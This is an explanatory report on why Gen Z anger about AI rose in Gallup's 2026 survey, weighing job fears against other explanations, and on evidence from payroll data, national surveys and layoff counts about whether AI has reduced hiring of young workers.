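Hrynowski told The 74 that his explanation was "one of my working theories". He suggested that high school seniors, and especially college students, might think AI is taking their jobs after they have spent years and a lot of money on a degree. He told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z were the angriest. He also said that mid-career workers can play around with AI without feeling as threatened by it as Gen Z does.

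Put together, his argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anger about AI rose.
2. The oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest.
3. They are the closest to the entry-level job market.
4. They believe AI is shrinking that market.
5. Therefore, fear about jobs is driving the anger.

Some young people do link their feelings about AI to job fears. Sydney Gill, a 19-year-old freshman at Rice University, told The New York Times that anything she was interested in "has the potential of maybe getting replaced" (*Half of Gen Z Uses A.I., but Their Feelings Are Souring*). She was optimistic about AI as a learning tool in high school but became less so when she had to choose a major. Still, she sounds more worried than angry. Other young adults told the Times that they disliked AI for replacing human interaction or spreading misinformation.

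Gallup's published results show that anger rose, but they don't include anger figures by age, so they don't show which age group is angriest. Hrynowski presumably saw unpublished figures by age.

Pew's surveys make an age difference plausible. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15% of teens aged 13 to 17 expected AI to have a negative effect on them personally over the next 20 years, and 26% expected a negative effect on society. Among adults under 30, the shares were 37% and 48%, according to Search Engine Journal. Pew surveyed the teens about five months before the adults, but this difference in timing does not easily explain gaps of 22 points. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most negative of all adult age groups on both questions.

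The oldest members of Gen Z may not be the closest to the entry-level job market, since many people aged 25 to 29 have already had their first job. The high school seniors and college students in Hrynowski's example are mostly between 17 and 22. If lost opportunity causes the anger, anger should peak among people who are looking for work or about to start, then level off or fall among those with a few years' experience. If anger keeps rising with age, the cause may be something else that changes with age, such as AI use. Older Gen Zers use AI less than K-12 students, and people who use it less are angrier.

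About three-quarters of young adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Hrynowski's theory doesn't require them to be right, because a graduate who wrongly blames AI for a rejection can be just as angry as one who blames it correctly.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A difference between older and younger respondents in 2026 can't by itself explain why anger rose after 2025. Aging also explains little of the rise. Even if anger were 20 points higher at 29 than at 14, one year of aging between the surveys would add only a little over 1 point. Job fears could explain the rest of the increase only if they had grown too.

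They did grow, and Pew's data offer some support for a connection. McClain and Park report the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share can be set beside the share expecting fewer jobs:

| Age group | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
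| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The groups come in the same order on both measures. If the measures were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 24. But there are only four groups, and some of the differences between them are within the margin of error. Concern is also not the same as anger. Young adults may have come to dislike AI for some other reason and become more pessimistic about everything connected with it, including jobs.

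People who have no career at stake can also be wary of AI. Adults aged 65 and over, most of whom have presumably retired, were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about it, at 59%.

### Why anxiety stayed level

In Gallup's survey, anger rose but anxiety did not. If young people were increasingly afraid for their careers, more of them would probably feel anxious too. *The relationship between perceived AI replacement threat and employment anxiety*, a study of English majors, explains that people tend to worry when they see a change as a threat to their goals or future chances. *Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety* cites research by Nguyen and colleagues in which seeing AI as a threat predicted both anger and anxiety.

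One reply is that expectations have settled, and that students' anxiety turns to anger once they are sure AI will take their future jobs and know whom to blame. There are signs of resignation. Talev found "fatalism" in young people's views of AI, and Hrynowski told Axios that the flat rate of AI use reflected a reluctant acceptance that AI is here to stay. In CBS News' *Why are more young people angry about AI?* (2026), the psychologist Julie Lee described Gen Zers who don't expect the adults around them to change anything but want empathy.

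If anger had replaced anxiety, though, anxiety should have fallen, unless about as many other people became anxious in the meantime. It seems more likely that people who were already anxious became angry as well. Gallup's 2025 figures show that the two feelings overlapped heavily:

- 30% of Gen Zers felt only negative emotions about AI (anxiety, anger or both), and 17% felt a mix of negative and positive ones. So 47% were anxious, angry or both.
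- 41% were anxious and 22% were angry, which adds up to 63%.
- The extra 16 points must be people counted twice, because they felt both.

About three-quarters of the angry respondents in 2025 were therefore also anxious. Anger could then have risen 9 points without any change in anxiety if some of the many anxious people who weren't yet angry became angry. This answers the objection to Hrynowski's theory, but it isn't evidence for the theory over others, because anxious people could have become angry about something other than jobs. Gallup hasn't published the overlap between anger and anxiety for 2026.

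Two changes could also have canceled out. Nervousness about an unfamiliar technology may have faded while worry about careers grew.

### Other explanations for the anger

In its report, Gallup suggests a broader cause than Hrynowski does, saying that skepticism may reflect concerns about both work and learning. Ellie Bulcena, a graduating MIT student, told CBS News that younger members of Gen Z were "cognitively cooked" because they would grow up relying on AI to think for them.

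When people explain their views of AI in their own words, this kind of worry comes up more often than jobs. McClain and colleagues found that among teens who expected AI to harm society, 34% mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity, and 25% mentioned jobs. Only about 380 teens were in that group, so the 9-point gap could be due to chance. The gap was wider among adults of all ages. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that 27% of those who rated AI's risks as high gave the erosion of human abilities and connections as their main reason. New Space Economy (2025) puts the share who gave job loss at 9%.

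These answers were about harm to society, not anger, and Pew collected them before Gallup's 2026 survey. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a young person who is angry about AI is angry about jobs. But worry about thinking skills does not easily explain why anger *rose*, because the share of Gen Zers who expected AI to hurt their critical thinking was no higher in 2026 (42%) than in 2025 (49%).

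Distrust of social media companies has a similar problem, because it grew too slowly to explain why anger jumped in a single year. Hrynowski raised it as a possible cause, noting that many respondents came of age as the surgeon general was calling for warnings about social media. Stewart and Tanner cite a 2023 analysis in which the youngest Americans had lost confidence in big technology companies faster than any other age group. Fortune (2026) describes an even earlier change, a decline in young workers' mental health that began in the early 2010s. These slow changes could still explain why Gen Z was ready to distrust AI. Two juries found in March 2026 that social media companies had harmed young people, but the verdicts probably came too late to affect the results, since Gallup finished its survey on March 4.

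Some young people object to the companies that make AI, or to having no say in its spread. Gbemi Odebode, an MIT student whom CBS News described as closer to angry than anxious, thinks AI is great for research but objects to companies pushing it on consumers with little oversight. She fears that "in the pursuit of profit, Americans will be left behind". Lee said many of her young patients feel that people are pushing AI on them and telling them to "just deal with it".

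This explanation fits the timing better, because AI spread quickly between the two surveys. For example, the share of K-12 students who could use AI tools on school computers rose from 36% to 49%. But Hrynowski told Walsh that students become a little less angry when a teacher shows them good ways to use AI, so access may matter less than whether anyone helps students use the tools.

Environmental damage is another common objection. Stewart and Tanner report that 49% of Gen Z are very or extremely concerned about the environmental impact of data centers, compared with 37% of all adults. This impact can matter even to people with an obvious reason to fear for their jobs. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one student who was not worried about displacement and was mainly concerned about AI's use of water and power.

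Young people may also be angry about the job market in general and direct some of that anger at AI. Entrepreneur's *Young Americans Think It's a Terrible Time to Find a Job* reports that 43% of Americans aged 15 to 34 thought it was a good time to find a job, compared with 64% of those 55 and over. Younger Americans' confidence fell 27 points between 2023 and 2025. Amelia Sexton, a 19-year-old student interviewed in Axios' *America's job market optimism gap is the worst in the world* (2026), applied for 30 summer jobs and heard nothing back from 25. Applicants who get no reply rarely learn whether AI was a factor.

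*Gen Z turning its back on AI isn't irrational* (Lichtenberg, 2026) combines several of these explanations. Lichtenberg argues that young people are passing judgment on schools that didn't prepare them, employers that stopped hiring them and a government that did nothing about either. On this view, job fears are part of the anger, but AI is not its only target.

### Anger among users and non-users

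Gen Zers who never use AI are more than three times as likely to be angry about it as daily users (59% versus 18%). These non-users make up 19% of Gen Z but, by a rough calculation from Gallup's figures, more than a third of those angry about AI.

Almost any explanation is consistent with this. Someone who fears AI will ruin her career may avoid it, and so may someone who objects to its effect on the environment. *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Sharon Freystaetter, who left a technology job over ethical concerns and said most of her immediate peers don't use AI and are "actively against it". In her circle, the objection seems to have come before the decision not to use AI. But using AI could also make people less angry, if they find it helpful or less impressive than they had feared.

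Pew asked American adults who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. The most common major reasons in *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) were lack of interest (60%), concern about personal information (54%) and distrust of the answers (45%). Fear for jobs was not one of the five, so the survey can't show how many people avoid AI because of it.

Accounts also conflict on whether daily users became angrier. Hrynowski told The 74 that these "super users" were "more angry" than a year earlier, and concluded that the change in mood was not simply a split between people who love AI and people who avoid it. But Gallup's report calls their anger "statistically similar" to the 2025 level.

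Both statements could be accurate. Only about 350 respondents in 2026 used AI daily, so the margin of error on a change in their anger is around 7 points. Their anger could have risen 5 points, for example, and Gallup would still have called it statistically similar. But a rise that small could also be chance, so the survey alone doesn't provide enough evidence for Hrynowski's claim.

If 18% of daily users were angry in both years, anger must have risen only among everyone else, from roughly 23% to 35%. The gap between the two groups would then have widened from about 5 points to 17, which is close to the pattern Hrynowski rejected.

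Daily users' excitement about AI fell 18 points and their hopefulness fell 11. They are still far more positive than non-users in the table of feelings, which contradicts Lichtenberg's interpretation of these declines as evidence that young people feel worse about AI the more they use it. Daily users' excitement fell further partly because it started higher. It dropped from about 62% to 44%, while excitement among people who never use AI dropped from about 10% to 4%.

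### How to test the theory

Gallup could run a first test of Hrynowski's theory with its existing data by publishing anger by single year of age or in narrow age bands, separately for students, workers and job seekers. The theory would gain support if anger had risen most among job seekers and students close to graduating.

Gallup could also compare anger among workers who see more risk than benefit in AI at work with anger among those who don't. But a large difference would be weak evidence that job fears explain the anger, because people who dislike AI tend to give negative answers to every question about it. A better analysis would measure how well each of several worries, such as jobs, thinking skills and distrust of AI companies, predicts anger when the others are held constant.

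*Is employment anxiety among vocal music students associated with AI replacement concerns?* compared general anxiety about AI with the belief that AI could replace vocal performance as predictors of students' anxiety about finding work. When the researchers accounted for other factors, general anxiety about AI was still a predictor, but the belief in replacement did not improve the prediction. The study measured anxiety, not anger, and singing may be a special case, but it does show that an apparent fear of replacement can be part of a broader anxiety about AI.

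The simplest new question would be an open-ended one, "What about AI makes you angry?" In a survey the size of the 2026 one, about 490 people would be eligible to answer, enough to estimate the share who mention jobs to within 6 or 7 percentage points. People don't always know why they feel as they do, so Gallup should also ask everyone whether they expect AI to make it harder for them to find or keep a job. It could then ask the same panel members both questions a year later and see whether those who had become more afraid for their jobs had also become angrier.

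## Whether AI has reduced hiring of young workers

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% in a large sample of payroll records. The number in less exposed jobs grew by about 10%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes the difference to employers hiring fewer beginners, not to layoffs. Economists disagree about how much of the difference AI caused, and national surveys show a much smaller gap or none.

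### Why AI might affect beginners first

Much of what new graduates offer employers is codified knowledge, which people learn from courses and manuals. Experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. Generative AI learns largely from text, so it should replace codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge. Beginners also tend to do routine work that a manager can check quickly, such as first drafts, basic analysis and simple code.

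Employers can shrink their junior staff without laying anyone off. Suppose a company has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, spread evenly by age. About 25 of them turn 26 each year, and others quit. If the company hires no young replacements, the group disappears within four years. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

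But AI could also make beginners more worth hiring. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites research in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices much more than that of experienced workers, partly by spreading the methods of the best staff. A junior analyst with a good assistant might learn in days what used to take months. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may also buy more of it, and the company may need more staff.

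Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger. When juniors become more productive, some companies may take on more work while others hire fewer juniors to do the same amount.

### How researchers measure AI exposure

Researchers estimate each occupation's AI exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, and compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones. They use these estimates because payroll records don't show whether AI has taken over part of someone's job.

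The Stanford team's main measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024) by Eloundou and colleagues. They took lists of tasks from O*NET, a U.S. government database of occupations, and had the language model GPT-4 judge whether such a model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. Tasks that would need additional software count for half:

exposure = share of tasks a language model could speed up by itself + ½ × share that would need additional software

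Suppose a language model could speed up eight of an occupation's 20 equally important tasks by itself, and six more with extra software. Each of those six counts as half a task, so the occupation's exposure is (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 55%.

The team's other main measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, counts what people ask the AI model Claude to do. It also separates automation, where Claude does a task for someone, from complementary use, where Claude helps the person do it.

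These measures predate the AI agents that now carry out long tasks by themselves. The GPT-4 ratings are from 2023, and the Claude data behind the team's main results are from March 2025 and cover only the consumer app. Some jobs in the "less exposed" groups may be quite exposed by now. If those jobs are losing young workers too, the measured gap is too small.

The team partly addressed this by repeating its analysis with Claude data collected up to April 2026, which include use by businesses' own software. The link between automation and falling youth employment was about as strong as before. Five other exposure measures gave similar results, although those measures date from 2018 to 2025.

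### What the payroll data show

ADP runs payrolls for companies that employ more than 26 million U.S. workers. The Stanford team studied companies with ADP records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These companies had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any one time. The team sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age.

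Total employment in the sample rose about 6% after November 2022. Even in the most exposed group it rose about 4%, so there is no sign of mass job loss. The exception is young workers in the two most exposed groups, which include software developers and customer service agents. Their 11% decline and the 10% growth in the other three groups produce the study's headline figure:

(1 − 0.11) ÷ (1 + 0.10) = 0.81, or 19% below

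For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 by June 2026. There would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed groups grew by about 10%.

The study also found that the share of young workers leaving their employers, whether they quit or lost their jobs, fell after 2022. It fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The share joining an employer fell more in exposed jobs. This is the pattern to expect if employers are hiring fewer young workers, rather than dismissing more of them.

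Pay changed much less than employment. Among young new hires, inflation-adjusted starting pay had no clear relationship with AI exposure. The data cover only base pay, so they would not show a cut in bonuses or stock awards.

The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. For workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation increase in automation was associated with employment growth that was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and smaller for older workers. Occupations where people use Claude to complement their work showed no such decline. A general hiring slump would not obviously produce this pattern, but occupations with a lot of automation, such as customer service and accounting, may have other things in common that could explain it.

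### Comparing jobs within the same company

The 19% figure could be misleading if exposed jobs happen to be in companies that are shrinking for unrelated reasons. The team therefore also compared more and less exposed jobs at the same company in the same month. An invented example with two employers shows what difference this makes:

| Young workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
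| Insurer, exposed jobs | 500 | 360 | −28% |
| Insurer, less exposed jobs | 50 | 40 | −20% |
| Care-home chain, exposed jobs | 50 | 54 | +8% |
| Care-home chain, less exposed jobs | 500 | 600 | +20% |
| Both, exposed jobs | 550 | 414 | −25% |
| Both, less exposed jobs | 550 | 640 | +16% |

Across both employers, young people held 35% fewer exposed jobs than they would have if those jobs had kept pace with other jobs. Most of that gap arises because the insurer was shrinking and the care-home chain was growing. If the insurer's exposed jobs had shrunk only as fast as its other jobs, they would employ 400 young people instead of 360. If the care-home chain's exposed jobs had grown as fast as its other jobs, they would employ 60 instead of 54. The same-company comparison therefore gives a 10% shortfall at each employer, even though one cut exposed jobs and the other added some.

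In the real data, this method gives a decline of about 7% for the most exposed group and about 11% for the second most exposed, both relative to the least exposed. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. But if exposure were driving the decline, the most exposed group should have declined the most.

Earlier versions of the study headlined this kind of estimate, first at 13% and then at 16% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). The team has since improved how it matches job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupation codes. With the first version's rules for choosing companies, the new data show a decline of only about 5% in the most exposed group, which could be chance. The second group's decline of about 12% held up.

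The 19% figure comes from the simpler comparison, so 13%, 16% and 19% don't form one worsening trend. On that simpler measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, a smaller increase than the headlines suggest. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) acknowledges that the weaker same-company results raise "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

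The same-company method can also miss effects of AI. If AI let the insurer cut every kind of job equally, or if the insurer lost customers to a startup that needs few staff, the lost jobs would look like ordinary shrinkage.

### Other explanations for the gap

The team tested several rival explanations by adjusting for other features of each occupation. These estimates compare employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups, using companies with records back to 2018:

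| Adjusted for | Growth gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, could be chance |

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. Graduates tend to work in jobs exposed to AI, but young graduates may be struggling for unrelated reasons, such as schooling they missed during the pandemic. The team replies that colleges teach the codified knowledge that AI reproduces best, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. It is hard to separate these explanations with the data because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. However, in occupations with few graduates, youth employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which supports the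 team's case.

A second problem, raised in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026), is that the groups were already moving apart before ChatGPT existed. In the ADP data, youth employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and then fell by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that only 13 of those 30 points reversed the boom. The gap was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and a simple return to normal should have stopped there. This is a good answer to the claim that the whole decline was a correction after the pandemic boom, but it doesn't show that AI caused the other 17 points.

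Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *The Trouble with Timing*, attribute the decline to interest rates rather than AI. They work for Google, which sells AI products. They point out that almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganized around it. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

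The Stanford team answers that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be among those least exposed to AI, and that the gap kept growing after rates peaked. But it measured that sensitivity using rate changes before 2020, and the measure isn't specific to young workers. The team also concedes in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that the decline in the same-company comparison became notable only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier drop. An effect that starts in 2024 is easier to attribute to AI, but smaller than the full decline since 2022.

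Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. New York Fed researchers found that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, according to a compilation by the software company IntuitionLabs. In data from online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When the Stanford team repeated their analysis on ADP data, the link with AI remained and the link with remote work shrank. The two teams used nearly the same method, so their results probably differ because of the data, and neither dataset is clearly better.

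### The smaller gap in national data

ADP's sample has too many large companies and too many people in exposed occupations to represent the whole country. This might explain why its results differ from those of the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households. In ADP's sample, youth employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024. In the Census survey, it grew only 2 points less, a gap that could be due to chance.

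In office industries (professional services, information and finance), the gap was similar, at 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. The two sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute some of the difference to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, in which case the sample would overstate how much work they lost.

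National studies have mostly found little effect on employment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. The Danish researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard, combined surveys of AI use with government registers of jobs and earnings. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that exposure to AI was related to changes in employment or unemployment. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Chandar, one of the Stanford authors, reached a similar result with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate.

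These results conflict less with the Stanford study than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so even a large drop in their hiring barely changes the total. The Stanford team also finds no economy-wide job loss.

### Evidence from employers and Goldman Sachs

Studies of individual employers address the question more directly because they can compare companies that adopted AI with companies that didn't. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* describes one by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at companies that adopted AI. Slower hiring explained most of the fall, as in the ADP data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies in the United Kingdom with high AI exposure also slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. However, companies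 choose whether to adopt AI, and some may adopt it because they want fewer junior employees.

U.S. government records also provide some support. In a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, Tucker found that fewer young people were entering jobs in industries exposed to AI. These records are more representative than ADP's, but they show workers' industries and not their occupations.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates in *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) that AI reduced U.S. payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, reports that the net jobs figure combines a loss of about 25,000 jobs a month where AI replaces workers with a gain of about 9,000 where it assists them. The bank found that the losses fell mostly on younger and less experienced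 workers.

*Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's estimate had fallen to about 11,000 jobs a month by June. Both this figure and the earlier, higher one come from a statistical model that relies on exposure scores, not from counts of people who lost jobs. Even the higher estimate is only about 190,000 jobs a year, or roughly 0.1% of U.S. employment. Goldman says the true effect is probably smaller, because the model doesn't fully count new work such as building data centers. But one group can still suffer a large loss when the national total is small, since an electrician's job on a construction site does little for a graduate who wanted to be an analyst.

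### Unemployment among graduates and young workers

The unemployment rate was 5.6% for recent college graduates and 4.2% for all workers in New York Fed data that ABC News reported in May 2026. Four years earlier, the two rates were nearly identical (Zahn, *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, 2026). The overall rate dropped to 4% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

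The Miami Herald gives a Gen Z unemployment rate of 8.3% for June 2026 but doesn't make clear where the figure comes from. It isn't directly comparable with the 5.6% for graduates, because Gen Z includes teenagers and people without degrees, and June is a bad month for young job seekers because many have just left school or college.

In the most recent detailed study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years to account for seasonal changes. They expected 2026 to be the first summer in which enough employers used AI for an effect to be visible. Unemployment did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't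 actively looking for one raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

Their result is strong evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market, but weaker evidence against lost opportunity. The design graduate working in a coffee shop is employed, so he doesn't add to the unemployment rate, but the payroll data would show one fewer young designer. Someone who gives up on finding work and goes to graduate school also drops out of Fairlie and Wu's figures. Irene Chang, a 21-year-old engineering graduate, told NPR that about 450 applications had led to 19 interviews and no offers (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). She would stop counting as unemployed if she took any job, even one outside engineering.

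Other researchers think employers are hiring fewer workers of all kinds. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market in which few workers lose their jobs but few openings appear. This hurts new entrants most because they don't already have jobs. *Class of 2026*, a series by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, points out that hiring is weak across industries, including those that employ few young graduates. In another post in the series, EPI adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI.

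AI is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the general rise in youth unemployment, though it could have made it worse in particular occupations. A companion analysis, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in the bank's district to "AI job demand". The district covers Arkansas and parts of six other states. The share of young people there who had jobs still rose, because of changes in how many were working or looking for work.

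### Lost opportunity or displacement

The evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI is much better than the evidence that they are laying workers off. In the ADP data, hiring of young people into exposed jobs fell, while those already in them became less likely to leave. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found the same pattern with different data. The main evidence of layoffs comes from California, where Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of an increase among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

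However, weak hiring is not in itself a sign of AI. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labor market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than job losses, but an ordinary slowdown affects people who are just starting out in the same way. The difference between occupations does point to AI, particularly because the decline is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks.

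AI has probably reduced openings for beginners in some office occupations, but the 19% gap is not a reliable measure of its effect. The same-company estimates of 7% and 11% are a better guide to the possible size of the effect at the companies studied, though remote work or changes in education could explain part of those too. Nationally, the effect is too small or too recent to show clearly in the unemployment figures.

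The evidence therefore supports students' fear of not finding a first job in a field exposed to AI more than it supports young workers' fear of losing their current jobs to AI.

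## Technology layoffs and how many were caused by AI

U.S. employers cited AI as a reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026, about 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In a Gallup survey described in James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason they lost their jobs. Much of the gap arises because the first figure counts cuts that employers announced and the second counts workers' own explanations for being laid off. Neither measures how many people AI has replaced.

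### Layoffs in the news before the survey

Some coverage of the Gen Z survey mentioned layoffs without naming the companies involved. *Gen Z's love-hate relationship with AI* (Hart, 2026) described a job market "marked by mass layoffs". *AI Adoption Rising. So Why Is Gen Z Trust Declining?* (Boser, 2026) said that several technology companies had cut staff at the start of 2026 and cited their AI investments as a factor. Axios and Gizmodo instead wrote about weaker prospects for beginners.

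Several well-known technology companies had announced cuts in 2025. Particle.news' *Report Tallies 55,000 U.S. Job Cuts Attributed to AI in 2025*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, lists four that linked them to automation:

| Company | Cuts in 2025 | Detail about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 15,000 jobs | None given |
| Amazon | About 14,000 corporate jobs | None given |
| Salesforce | About 4,000 support jobs | AI handled up to half the workload |
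| IBM | A low single-digit percentage of staff | Chatbots had replaced several hundred human resources jobs |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in early November that Amazon, UPS and Target were part of a "recent spate of layoffs." Block, Snap and Atlassian also announced large cuts in 2026 and cited AI, according to the Chinese financial news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), which doesn't date the announcements.

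Layoffs were prominent in the news just before Gallup began its survey on February 24. Employers announced 108,435 job cuts in January, the most for any January since 2009, according to Trading Economics' *December US Job Cuts Lowest in 17 Months*. On January 22, Fortune (2026) blamed the previous year's technology cuts on the rapid spread of AI and overhiring during the pandemic.

This news could have influenced the answers. People tend to think a danger is more common when they can easily recall examples, and thousands of job cuts at a famous company are easy to remember. A young worker might have thought of them when Gallup asked about AI's risks in the workforce.

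The timing of the layoffs doesn't show that they changed anyone's answer. Gallup published no question about what news respondents had seen. Its previous survey was almost a year earlier, so opinion could have shifted at any time in between.

Layoffs in general are also a poor explanation for the rise in perceived risk, because employers announced more of them before the 2025 survey than before the 2026 survey. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026) counts about 222,000 cuts in January and February 2025. Adding the February figure in Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* to January's gives about 157,000 for the same months of 2026. Layoff news could still explain the rise if young people found cuts blamed on AI more worrying than other cuts, such as the wave of federal layoffs that began in February 2025.

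AI became the most common reason employers gave for job cuts only in March 2026, and Gallup finished its survey on March 4. The March figures came out on April 2, a week before the sponsors released the survey results. Journalists explaining the results therefore had more recent evidence of AI-related layoffs than most respondents could have had.

If a large layoff made the news partway through the survey, Gallup could compare answers from before and after it. This test would be weak because, with about 610 workers split into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference would be around 11 points.

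### Three meanings of "AI layoff"

A company that links a layoff to AI may mean any of three things:

- AI now does work that the laid-off staff used to do. This is displacement.
- The company cut staff to help pay for AI, such as chips, data centers or specialist engineers. AI may not be able to do any of the lost jobs.
- The company wanted to cut staff for other reasons, such as weak sales or overhiring, and gave AI as the explanation. Critics call this "AI-washing".

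A company's work and spending after layoffs can help show what role AI played. If AI has displaced staff, the company should be doing about the same amount of the same work with fewer people. If it cut staff to pay for AI, its AI spending should rise as its payroll falls, while the remaining staff take on the work or the company stops doing it. In a case of AI-washing, the company would have made the same cuts without AI.

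Salesforce's cut of 4,000 support jobs looks most like displacement by AI, because the company said AI was handling up to half the workload. Someone could check that claim against the number of customer requests that staff and AI each resolved, but it doesn't prove that AI replaced all 4,000 people. "Up to half" is a maximum, and the company could also have moved some work to contractors or accepted slower service. Salesforce sells AI software for customer service, so it has a commercial reason to present its own support department as a success.

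IBM announced that it would cut a low single-digit percentage of its workforce, which means thousands of jobs at a company its size. Chatbots displaced workers in several hundred human resources jobs, but calling the whole reduction an AI layoff would assume that AI had also taken over the rest of the work.

A layoff can also have more than one cause. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, attributed the technology industry's job losses in 2025 to both its fast adoption of AI and its overhiring in the previous decade. A company with too many programmers may find it easier to cut 500 of them once AI can do part of their work. In that case, neither cause alone would have led to the same cut, so there may be no correct number of jobs lost to AI.

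### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

The best-known count of layoffs attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. It tracks job-cut announcements and records the reasons employers give. It has listed AI as a reason since 2023. In October 2025 it tracked nearly 450 job-cut plans, according to its *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2025).

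| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI's share rose partly because total job cuts fell. In 2025, about 315,000 cuts came from DOGE, the Trump administration's program to shrink the federal government, and from its effects on organizations that relied on federal money. Without those cuts, AI's share in 2025 would have been about 6%, so most of the increase would remain.

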